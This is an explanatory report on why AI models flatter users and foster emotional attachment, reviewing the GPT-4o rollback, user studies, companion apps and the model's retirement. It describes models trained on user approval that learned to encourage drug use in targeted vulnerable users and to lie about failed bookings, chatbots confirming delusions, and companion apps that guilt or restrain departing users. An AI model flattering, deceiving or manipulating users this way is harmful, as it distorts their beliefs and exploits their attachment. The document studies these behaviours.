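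OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The employees who spoke to the Times also said that the training gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked. But OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, and it described no experiment that tested the thumbs-up signal separately from the other changes. The case for blaming training on user approval is good, but it rests largely on the judgement of people inside the company.

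Many users also disliked HH, which seems odd if their approval produced it. One likely reason is that a thumbs-up applies to a single reply, and praise that is pleasant once becomes tiresome or alarming when every idea receives it. Another is that the people who complained publicly may have differed from those who quietly came back.

### What the safer models cost

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to hold back a model if its behaviour raised concerns, even when its A/B test results were good. OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy test before April, although its published guidelines already discouraged sycophancy and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

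The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, though these cases can't show how many of the people would have become ill anyway. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. An October update improved how GPT-5 responded to people in distress. A Stanford psychiatrist who helped test GPT-5 told The Times that it was better than its predecessor at detecting mental health problems.

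Some users found GPT-5 cold. That October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all staff, according to four employees who could see the message. He wrote that the safer version was not connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. The message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% by year's end. That month, Altman said the company had eased the serious mental health problems and could let ChatGPT act more like a friend again. Users can now choose among personalities.

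Nobody has published how much use OpenAI lost by making ChatGPT less flattering. ChatGPT's weekly users grew by about 60% between April and October 2025, so any loss was probably slower growth rather than a decline. But the message shows that managers linked the safer model to lower use and responded by setting a target of more daily users.

### What came before and since

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) took a small open model that already had safety training and trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down from users played by other language models. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs, and approved when it encouraged them. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and failed, and users, who could not see the failure, disliked being told about it. Within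 a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging drug use in the first setting and lying that it had made the bookings in the second.

The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while it gave nearly everyone else sound advice. A company checking average behaviour could easily miss this. Standard sycophancy tests often showed little change, and after the researchers mixed in safety training, the model's scores improved but it still behaved harmfully. Filtering out bad conversations stopped the booking assistant from lying, but the assistant then began talking users out of booking.

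Because the users were simulated and the researchers decided what they would reward, the experiment shows what a model can learn from a few people who reward harm, but not how many real people do. HH later showed a milder version of the problem in a real product. Its flattery seems to have been general, with no sign that the training had singled out vulnerable people.

Later work has found that flattery can also arise without user approval ratings. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a description of the user just before the question, the rate at which the models wrongly agreed rose by 7 percentage points. An assistant that remembers its users may therefore flatter them more without any further training. OpenAI also saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

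Replacing human raters with AI judges may not solve the problem either. Shapira and colleagues favour feedback based on explicit rules or AI oversight because it avoids raters' biases. But when the Meta researchers had AI judges mark answers for qualities such as empathy and supportiveness, a small model trained on those marks wrongly agreed more often, by about 3 points, than one trained on marking rules that played them down. The researchers had picked qualities likely to have this effect, and among randomly chosen ones, some increased wrongful agreement and others reduced it. Still, a company that writes "be supportive" into its marking rules could bring back the flattery it was trying to remove.

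### Whether flattery is a choice

A provider's incentives matter much more if the flattery RLHF produces is avoidable. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents had reduced sycophancy and nine other faults in small open models. For sycophancy, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 searched the research literature, proposed training methods and tried them on Qwen3.5-2B, with about 30 minutes on one chip for each method.

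The best method closed 26.4% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. It first made a less sycophantic copy of the model by pushing the model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with flattery, then trained the original model to answer as the copy did. Training only on examples of good answers closed at most 6% of the gap. The best method for each of the ten faults also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen.

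Results varied widely across the three tests behind the average. The method closed 68% of the gap on a test of whether the model's feedback changes to please the user, and 33% on a test of whether it takes the user's side in personal disputes. The third test checks whether the model keeps to a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one. The overall figure is a geometric mean, which one weak result pulls down, so the method must have closed only about 8% of the gap on this test. A model this small may not have learned many of the answers well enough to keep to them.

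According to Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the work, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap across the ten faults, and the smallest share was for sycophancy. The training may also have made the models worse at following instructions. Their scores on this fell in all ten cases, by as much as 12 points, although each drop was within the margin of error.

A provider can reduce flattery, but nobody has shown how to remove it. The 26.4% came from half an hour of training on a very small model, and a large company can do much more. GPT-5, released within four months of the rollback, was less validating than GPT-4o. How much flattery remains in a product therefore depends partly on what the provider is willing to spend and give up. Releasing HH was clearly a choice, since OpenAI could have kept the old model.

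Better answers would also help. Suppose the man with the restaurant gets a tactful reply that explains the parking problem and suggests another site, and that reply scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.8 for approval. Flattery then scores higher only if the weight on approval exceeds 0.75. A provider could also subtract points whenever an answer agrees with a false belief, as Shapira and colleagues propose. In the earlier example, where agreement scored 0.4 higher than correction, a penalty of 0.4 would keep the model at its original 20%.

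The penalty requires a reliable way to detect both the false belief and the agreement. This is fairly easy for a wrong date or a faulty sum, but much harder for advice that nobody can check, such as the marriage advice described earlier. The assistant can also agree with a user by leaving things out.

Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements last through further reinforcement learning. Providers update their assistants many times a year, and each update trained on user approval could bring back some of the flattery.

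## What flattery does to users and whether they come back for it

Training on approval can make an assistant flatter its users, but a provider gains from this only if flattered people come back more often than people who get candid answers. OpenAI employees say the withdrawn GPT-4o update did bring people back more often, though the company has published no figures on it. Several research teams have since tested the idea. In one set of experiments, people preferred a flattering chatbot and were less willing to apologise after using it. In another, a flattering chatbot improved people's decisions, and an even more flattering version was slightly less popular.

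### How often assistants take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 AI models with human advisers. On 3,027 requests for everyday advice, people endorsed what the asker had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and the models did so about 48 percentage points more often. The researchers also took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts whose readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The models also endorsed 47% of 6,560 statements about doing something potentially harmful, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

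The paper's headline claim is that AI affirms users 49% more often than people do. The 49% seems to be the average of the three results, which would make it a gap in percentage points. It can't be a relative increase, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero.

For the advice requests, the researchers counted only answers that clearly approved or disapproved. For a typical model that was 885 of the 3,027, because most answers gave suggestions without passing judgement. The models still approved much more often than people when the researchers counted in other ways. The models, which include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, are also old by now. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a preprint, dates the tests to between March and August 2025.

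*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), a larger comparison, suggests that assistants have not become much more flattering since. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies. Each message described a decision and which way the user was leaning. All 54 models gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The average imbalance has grown since 2024, but so slowly that the rise could be chance. At that pace, models would take ten years to become as sycophantic as a version instructed to encourage users' leanings.

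### What one conversation does

Cheng and colleagues tested the effect of flattery on 2,405 Americans in three experiments. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own lives, such as a time they had excluded somebody, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half talked to a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other half to one instructed to treat it as unreasonable and unacceptable. Afterwards, people who had used the approving chatbot rated themselves about one point (25%) more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were half a point (10%) less willing to apologise or make amends.

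In the other two experiments, people imagined that they had written one of the Reddit posts. They read a single reply and then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. Of those who read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read an approving one. Participants who thought an AI had written the reply trusted it less than those who thought a human had, but flattery influenced both groups equally.

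In Conlon and Schwardmann's main experiment, about 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30 involving money, risk and public policy, such as how much of three dollars to send to a stranger or how much tax a household owes. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or chatted with a chatbot for about three minutes. Some got a chatbot that behaved much like ChatGPT, and others got a version with an added instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning.

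The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since about 62% of the arguments it raised supported the person's leaning, yet it moved people away from that leaning. Among people who decided without a chat, those who leaned towards a high answer ended up 1.03 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers are spread) above those who leaned towards a low one. Chatting lowered the high group's answers by 0.11 and raised the low group's by 0.10, which shrank the gap by about a fifth. In the more flattering version, 77% of the arguments supported the person's leaning, and the gap hardly changed.

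Flattery therefore had an effect, but in the ordinary chatbot something else outweighed it. Conlon and Schwardmann think it was new information. Someone who leans towards saving her money has probably already thought of the reasons to save, so a reason to spend is more likely to be new to her. A chatbot that flatters her by giving three arguments for saving and two for spending may still move her towards spending.

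This explanation fits the tasks that had a right answer, where chatting with the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. On matters of taste, nobody can say whether moving away from a first leaning is an improvement. People became more certain of their choices, but that is weak evidence that the choices improved, because the more flattering chatbot made people even more certain while apparently reducing their errors less.

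Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. About 85% correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic, and 82% expected a sycophantic chatbot to push people further in the direction they were leaning. Only six predicted what happened, which was that the chatbot drew people back, while flattery by itself pushed them further.

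### Why both results can be true

The two teams compared flattery with different things. Cheng and colleagues compared an approving chatbot with a disapproving one, so their experiment doesn't show how much each chatbot changed people's minds. Suppose a man starts out rating how right he is at 5 out of 7. If the approving chatbot would raise his rating to 5.2 and the disapproving one would lower it to 4.2, the difference is one point, but flattery accounts for only 0.2 of that. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval.

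Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), a team that also included Cheng and Lee, did compare a flattering chatbot with a neutral one in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the flattering chatbot did not make them blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot. This suggests that the disapproving chatbot may have caused much of the difference in the earlier experiments, although the two studies did not ask people exactly the same questions.

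The disapproving chatbot may still be a fair basis for comparison. Readers of the Reddit posts had decided that the writers were in the wrong, and a good friend might have told the writers so. Someone who takes a quarrel to a flattering assistant instead of to that friend loses the chance to be corrected, even if the assistant leaves her no worse off than if she had asked nobody.

The subject matters too, because an assistant can work out a tax bill but has few independent facts to offer about a quarrel. Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear difference between moral decisions and other kinds, but the moral decisions they studied involved things like sharing a few dollars with a stranger, which put little of anyone's self-respect at stake. They accept that flattery could do more harm where people's egos or identities are involved.

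Their chats were also short, with four or five chatbot replies each. Flattery might have very different effects on someone who returns to the same worry a hundred times.

### How false certainty can build up

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine long conversations. The user in the model is an ideal Bayesian, who updates her beliefs exactly as the rules of probability require.

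Suppose she wonders whether a vaccine is dangerous. It is safe, but she starts out thinking it equally likely to be safe or dangerous. In each round she tells the chatbot one of these two views, and the more strongly she believes a view, the more often she expresses it. The chatbot then looks up two facts and tells her one. Because the vaccine is safe, each fact has a 60% chance of being reassuring and a 40% chance of being alarming. If it were dangerous, these chances would be reversed. An honest chatbot picks one of the two facts at random. A flattering one tells her whatever best supports the view she has just expressed, and may make it up. In the first version of the model, she believes the chatbot is honest.

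If she says she is worried and the chatbot gives her an alarming fact, her belief that the vaccine is dangerous rises from 0.5 to

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.60

She is now more likely to express worry in the next round. If she does, and the chatbot supports her again, her belief rises to

(0.6 × 0.6) / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.69

The table continues this calculation for an unbroken run of alarming replies. The last three columns show how likely her next reply is to be alarming too, depending on the type of chatbot.

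| Alarming replies so far | Her belief that the vaccine is dangerous | Honest chatbot | Flattering chatbot, true facts only | Flattering chatbot that can invent facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 45% | 60% |
| 2 | 69% | 40% | 49% | 69% |
| 3 | 77% | 40% | 53% | 77% |
| 6 | 92% | 40% | 60% | 92% |
| 12 | 99% | 40% | 64% | 99% |

The honest chatbot will probably give her more reassuring facts than alarming ones in the end, whatever she believes in the meantime. A flattering chatbot becomes more likely to give alarming replies as she grows more convinced that the vaccine is dangerous, even if it tells her nothing false. Once she is about 71% sure, the true facts it selects are more likely to confirm her mistake than to correct it.

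Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of flattery and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of a falsehood. This almost never happened with an honest chatbot, but it happened in half of the conversations when the chatbot always flattered the user and could invent facts. Limiting the chatbot to true facts made this less common but did not eliminate it.

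The researchers then modelled a user who knows that the chatbot might be flattering her and tries to work out how often. She was far less likely to end up deluded. She easily noticed constant flattery and stopped trusting the chatbot. But a chatbot that flattered her half the time or less still misled her more often than an honest one. Flattery that used only true statements was more effective at misleading her than flattery that used invented ones, probably because it was harder to detect.

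Something like this has happened to real people. After weeks of talking to a chatbot, Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. He eventually suspected the chatbot was flattering him, but his delusions continued.

The model shows that flattery can mislead someone who reasons perfectly, but it can't show how often flattery misleads real people. The model's user never talks to a doctor, a friend or a rival assistant. Her chatbot can also cherry-pick because it reports only one of its two facts in each round. Real assistants usually offer several arguments, and in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment more than a third of these went against the person's leaning.

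### Weeks of use and real conversations

In their main study, Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. Some had twelve conversations about personal matters with a flattering chatbot, a neutral one or one that challenged their views, while a control group used no chatbot. The researchers chose topics in which people were considering or had done something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

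By the end, people in the flattering group were less satisfied with their real social lives than those in the neutral group (5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70), though they spent just as much time with other people. The researchers attribute much of the difference in satisfaction to how well people felt understood. Both groups felt better understood by other people than by their chatbot, but the gap was 0.56 points in the neutral group and only 0.13 in the flattering group.

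The effect is small, and the researchers had listed social satisfaction as an exploratory measure, not a main outcome. The flattering chatbot had no detectable effect on how understood people felt by others or on their willingness to admit they might be wrong. Three weeks is also too short to tell whether the dissatisfaction would grow or fade. But the finding is interesting because it didn't require anyone to believe anything false. The chatbot was easy to talk to, and friends may have seemed like harder work by comparison.

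In *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic used AI models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The study looked for conversations that could give users a false picture of reality, replace their moral judgement with Claude's, or lead them to hand over personal decisions. The most common severe problem, found in about one conversation in 1,300, was a false picture of reality. It usually came from Claude agreeing with what users already believed, and only rarely from Claude inventing facts. For example, Claude sometimes confirmed users' suspicions that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them.

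About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for one of these problems, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Some users evidently acted on what Claude had told them. A number sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But most of those who had adopted a false belief still held it when the conversation ended, so a provider may hear few complaints from the people its assistant has misled most.

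The model's ratings were imperfect, but on a test set more than 95% of them were within one level of a human's. The researchers also saw only single conversations, so they could not tell what most people did afterwards.

### Whether people want more flattery

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated approving replies 9% to 15% higher for quality than disapproving ones. They also trusted the approving chatbot more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. Some called it "objective" or "honest", even though it had been told to take their side.

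Ibrahim and colleagues asked 500 people to try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which, and then choose one to keep talking to. They chose the flattering one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

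Conlon and Schwardmann's participants did not prefer the more flattering chatbot, even though the results above seem to encourage providers to flatter users as much as possible. They rated it slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though these differences are tiny. The same people preferred GPT-5.2 to the older GPT-4o by 5.6 points, so they cared considerably more about which model they were talking to than about extra flattery.

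Naveed and Fain (2026) help reconcile these findings in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They gave GPT-5.4-mini four personalities. One had no special instructions, two were flattering to different degrees, and an "objective" one put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful. In a test where a user keeps pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, the version with no special instructions 60%, and the most flattering version 9%.

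About 200 people then discussed policies such as a four-day working week with one of the four versions. Satisfaction on a five-point scale was 3.76 for the objective version and 4.41 for the ordinary one. People also found the objective version less respectful and trusted it less. Neither flattering version did significantly better than the ordinary one on any of these measures. In a second experiment, people used the versions to get feedback on emails they had written, and their final drafts were about equally good whichever one they used.

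| Study | Comparison | Which one people preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Approving or disapproving | Approving |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Flattering, neutral or challenging | Flattering, with 54.6% of choices |
| Naveed and Fain | Ordinary or objective | Ordinary |
| Naveed and Fain | Ordinary or extra flattering | No clear difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary or extra flattering | Ordinary, by a small margin |

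Today's assistants already agree with users a great deal, and providers may have settled on roughly the amount most people like. People seem to dislike an assistant that flatters them less, but they gain little from one that flatters them more.

Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and satisfaction in separate tests, so they did not show that people prefer wrong answers. They also could not tell whether people disliked the objective version for disagreeing with them or for how it disagreed. One result from Cheng and colleagues suggests that manner matters. When both advisers wrote in a neutral, machine-like style, people rated the approving one's moral integrity about 0.6 points higher on a scale from 0 to 7. When both were warm and informal, this gap almost disappeared. The estimate is imprecise, and warmth did not clearly change people's other ratings, such as quality or willingness to return.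 Still, an assistant that disagrees kindly may lose less goodwill than a blunt one.

Averages also hide how differently people react to flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examined Reddit discussions of ChatGPT from the second half of 2025. Many users found the praise irritating, and one described wanting to scream at the chatbot to just answer the question. Others, especially people who were isolated or dealing with trauma or mental illness, sought out its affirmation. People who complain about flattery online are not typical users, so the discussions can't show how common each reaction is. But they suggest that some of the people who most want flattery may also be among those it could harm most.

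Among the conversations that users chose to rate in Anthropic's data, those with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, moral judgements or decisions also got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Sharma and colleagues note that this may reflect a real wish to defer to someone else as well as a weakness of short-term ratings. Either way, a provider that trained on these ratings would reward some of the conversations it should worry about most.

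### What this means for a provider

This evidence suggests that a provider whose assistant already flatters about as much as its rivals has little to gain from more flattery. The main counterevidence is the return rate that employees reported for the GPT-4o update. It reflected what real customers did, whereas the experiments relied on ratings or stated preferences from paid participants. But the update changed several things at once, so flattery may not have been what brought people back.

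Reducing flattery looks riskier for the provider. A provider that tested something like Naveed and Fain's objective version on its users would probably see satisfaction fall. Other measures might look better, since people in their study exchanged about as many messages with the objective version as with the others, and their emails were no worse.

The provider could limit this risk by making its assistant more candid only where flattery does the most harm, in conversations about relationships and health. It could leave software conversations unchanged, since they made up about 40% of conversations in Anthropic's data and rarely caused problems. But a user who wants support during a quarrel may be the one most likely to resent candour. Letting users choose a personality won't solve this either, since more than half of the people in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment chose the flattering chatbot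 even after trying the alternatives.

A provider could also measure something other than immediate approval. If an assistant persuades a woman that she owes her sister no apology, she may give it a thumbs-up and return the next day. Her sister, whom the advice also harms, may not be a customer. The provider would learn more by asking the woman a month later how the quarrel turned out and whether she was glad she had taken the advice.

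## Emotional attachment as a way to keep users

Attachment here means an emotional bond strong enough that separation hurts, so it is the emotional side of dependence. It can keep a user coming back for years, longer than flattery might, because the user wants that particular assistant.

A user's emotional attachment to a chatbot is worth money to the company even if the chatbot's answers never improve. Suppose an app charges $20 a month and 10% of its subscribers cancel each month. The average subscriber then stays for ten months and pays $200. If attachment halves the cancellation rate, the average subscriber stays for twenty months and pays $400. Attached users may also accept a higher price, and they return more often, which lets a company that sells ads show them more. A rival with a better product cannot easily win them over, because they would miss the character they already know.

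### Companions by design and by drift

Users of apps such as Replika, Character.AI and Chai choose or create a character to talk to as a friend or partner. These apps sell companionship, so their revenue depends on attachment from the start. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that people spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with general ones like ChatGPT.

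Far more people seem to find companionship in a general assistant than in an app built for it. In a survey of 2,028 British adults reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 33% had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Of that 33%, 68% had used a general assistant and 5% a companion app.

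Many people who come to use chatbots for emotional support don't plan to. For *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), Vecchione, Ye and colleagues interviewed 18 Americans who used general assistants this way, and followed some of them for several months. Most had started with emails, schoolwork or planning, and gradually began discussing their relationships and worries without noticing the change. One realised only after wondering why a conversation had been so upsetting. Several had lost access to therapy or could not afford it, including one who could not pay $200 for therapy but could get a chatbot subscription for $20. The researchers recruited only people who already used AI for emotional support, so the interviews show how this change happens but not how often.

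### When a user says goodbye

People spend as long in many companion apps as they do in games, but the apps lose many users over time, so the companies have a reason to care about the moment when someone leaves. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (HBS AI Institute, 2026) summarises a 2025 study of that moment by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues.

The team had a language model play the user in short chats with six popular apps and then say goodbye, 200 times on each app. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies tried to keep the user from leaving, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was to complain that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies hinted at something the user would miss, claimed to be hurt, demanded an answer, ignored the goodbye or described physically restraining the user. The sixth app, Flourish, which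 is designed for mental wellbeing, never did any of this.

The audit can't show whether anyone designed these replies. A model that has learned from romantic fiction and users' reactions might become clingy without being told to. But Flourish shows that a company can avoid clingy replies, and sometimes the appeal is in the company's own interface. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) quotes Character.AI's message to people deleting their accounts, which warned that they would lose "the love that we shared".

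De Freitas's team measured the effect by having 1,161 people chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies, and people could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

| The companion's reply to a goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Likelihood of quitting the app (0–100) |
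|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hinted that it had one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Described grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demanded an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complained that the user was leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Said that it needed the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people longer, but the largest gain was only 82 seconds. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, and enjoyment had no detectable effect. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, three-quarters of the people repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely.

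The hint worked just as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. This is weak evidence about attachment, because politeness and curiosity are enough to delay the departure of someone who has just met the chatbot. The experiments cannot show how the same words would affect someone who has talked to one companion every night for a year.

The last column matters more for a company's incentives. Neediness and force made people want to quit, so a company that cares about its reputation has a reason to remove them. The hint held people longest and did the imaginary company no measurable harm. Customers' reactions may therefore discourage the crude tactics but not the most effective one, although the research also found that the hint works somewhat less well when people suspect manipulation.

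### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish "liking", the pleasure something gives, from "wanting", the drive to continue. The two usually go together, but someone may pick up a phone forty times a day and enjoy it less each month. Kirk and colleagues tested whether AI companionship could separate the two.

The researchers needed to control how strongly an AI sought a relationship, and a participant can talk a chatbot out of following instructions. So they found a pattern in the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, that corresponded to relationship-seeking, and added or subtracted it at five doses as the model wrote. At +1 the model was warm, described its own feelings and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user. At −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual.

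Each participant talked to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed their emotional lives and half discussed British policy. A separate group of 1,506 people had one session.

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because people had tired of the warm versions and grown fonder of the cold ones. They never found the warm versions more helpful.

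People's desire to talk to the models did not fade. Each week they rated how sad they were that their conversations had ended, and the ratings were 6 points higher with the warm versions. Sadness rose in every group, slightly faster with the warm versions, and mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose the model. After four weeks, the warm versions had also raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by about 6 points, while a single session had no such effect.

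The strongest effects came at a dose of +0.5. At +1, people found the model less appealing and grew less attached to it. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they became more relationship-seeking each year. The typical 2025 model corresponded to a dose of about 0.28. A company trying to maximise attachment would therefore make its assistant somewhat warmer than that, but well short of gushing.

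Wanting rose while liking fell in 23% of participants, which the researchers regard as a sign of possible dependence. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person shows this pattern. Their figures imply that the pattern appeared in roughly 21% of people with a cold version and 25% with a warm one, so most cases were not due to warmth. For people who had a warm version and also talked about their emotional lives, they estimate one extra case for every 11.

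None of this is a diagnosis. Because the researchers paid people to take part, the trial shows how much people said they would miss the AI, but not whether they would have come back or paid for it themselves. The warm versions lifted people's mood right after a conversation, but a month of using them made no detectable difference to depression, anxiety, loneliness or social connection.

The trial shows how quick tests can mislead a provider. A/B tests and ratings of single replies measure people's reactions when warmth appeals to them most, so they overstate how much people will like it later. Warmth can also bring flattery. When the researchers raised the dose from −1.5 to +1.5, a wider range than the trial used, the model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% to 89%.

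### ChatGPT and loneliness

OpenAI and researchers at the MIT Media Lab studied emotional attachment to ChatGPT in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025). They used automatic classifiers to look for emotional content in more than 3 million conversations, without anyone reading them. They concentrated on voice mode and compared its heaviest users with a random sample of the others. In a survey of about 4,000 users, only a minority of either group thought of ChatGPT as a friend. Most people used ChatGPT in a neutral or practical way, and a small group produced a large share of the emotional conversations, so a company that looked only at the typical user would miss the people most affected, as with flattery.

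In the companion trial, Fang and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Some typed, some spoke to a neutral voice and some to a more expressive one. At the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But the researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or people whose month was going badly may have turned to ChatGPT more.

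The researchers did assign which participants used the expressive voice. Those participants used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for those who typed, but they were less emotionally dependent than the typists for the same amount of use. So a more human-sounding product can raise engagement without raising dependence, at least over four weeks. Among heavy users, practical conversations were associated with more dependence than open-ended ones, which suggests that people can also become attached through help with ordinary tasks.

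### The removal of GPT-4o

OpenAI found out how attached some users were to GPT-4o, the model at the centre of that year's flattery episode, when it replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025. Users protested, and within days Sam Altman promised to keep GPT-4o for people with paid plans, which gave free users who missed it a reason to subscribe.

When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's final retirement, it said that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their work to other models and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". It had since added controls for warmth and enthusiasm to the newer models, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026.

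The remaining users were upset about losing GPT-4o. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that thousands of messages about the model arrived during a live podcast with Altman, and that some users built their own copies through OpenAI's developer service, where the model was still available. One user wrote that other models could say "I love you" but only GPT-4o had made them feel it.

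Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates the group at about 100,000 people, assuming that ChatGPT had 100 million daily users. That assumption looks low, since OpenAI reported over 900 million weekly users the same month. If OpenAI's 0.1% referred to weekly users, the group was about 900,000 people. Only subscribers could choose GPT-4o, so the share among them was well above 0.1%.

OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o is evidence that a provider will sometimes act against attachment. Its newer models also had safeguards that discouraged the kind of relationship some users had formed with GPT-4o. But even if all 900,000 people had been paying $20 a month and had cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $18 million a month, a small sum for a company that now takes in more than $3 billion.

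Attachment to one version of a model is also inconvenient for a provider, which has to keep an old system running for a few people. Providers replace models quickly. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI removed GPT-5.1, which it had made warmer in response to the protests, from ChatGPT less than a month after GPT-4o. Attachment to ChatGPT as a whole is much more useful to the company because it survives each update, and the warmth controls may encourage it.

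### Paying to keep a companion

The protests show that people valued GPT-4o, but a company makes money from attachment only if it can charge for it. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) studied 3,930 Reddit posts that a classifier had labeled as likely written by teenagers about their relationships with chatbots. One writer kept renewing a paid plan because losing access felt unbearable. Another, who didn't really have the money, was thinking of paying to see how a new companion would develop without the free version's restrictions.

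Namvarpour and colleagues call this a shift from emotional to economic dependence. The user is attached to the character, and the company controls the price, the character's memory and behaviour, and whether the service is running. One person had a panic attack on finding the site down. Others copied old conversations into new accounts or tried to rebuild the service themselves. Someone who considered recreating a character elsewhere said it would not feel like the same companion, so a cheaper or better rival can't make up for this kind of loss.

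Some chatbot characters seemed upset when users said they would be away. Such reactions can affect even users who know the companion is artificial. One such user felt guilty about pursuing a classmate because it seemed to hurt the chatbot.

The study can't show how many teenagers pay because they feel attached. The researchers searched for posts about attachment and overuse, inferred the writers' ages from the text, and grouped complaints about subscriptions with complaints about updates, filters and lost data. The combined group made up about 15% of the posts.

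### Comfort, and whether to call it addiction

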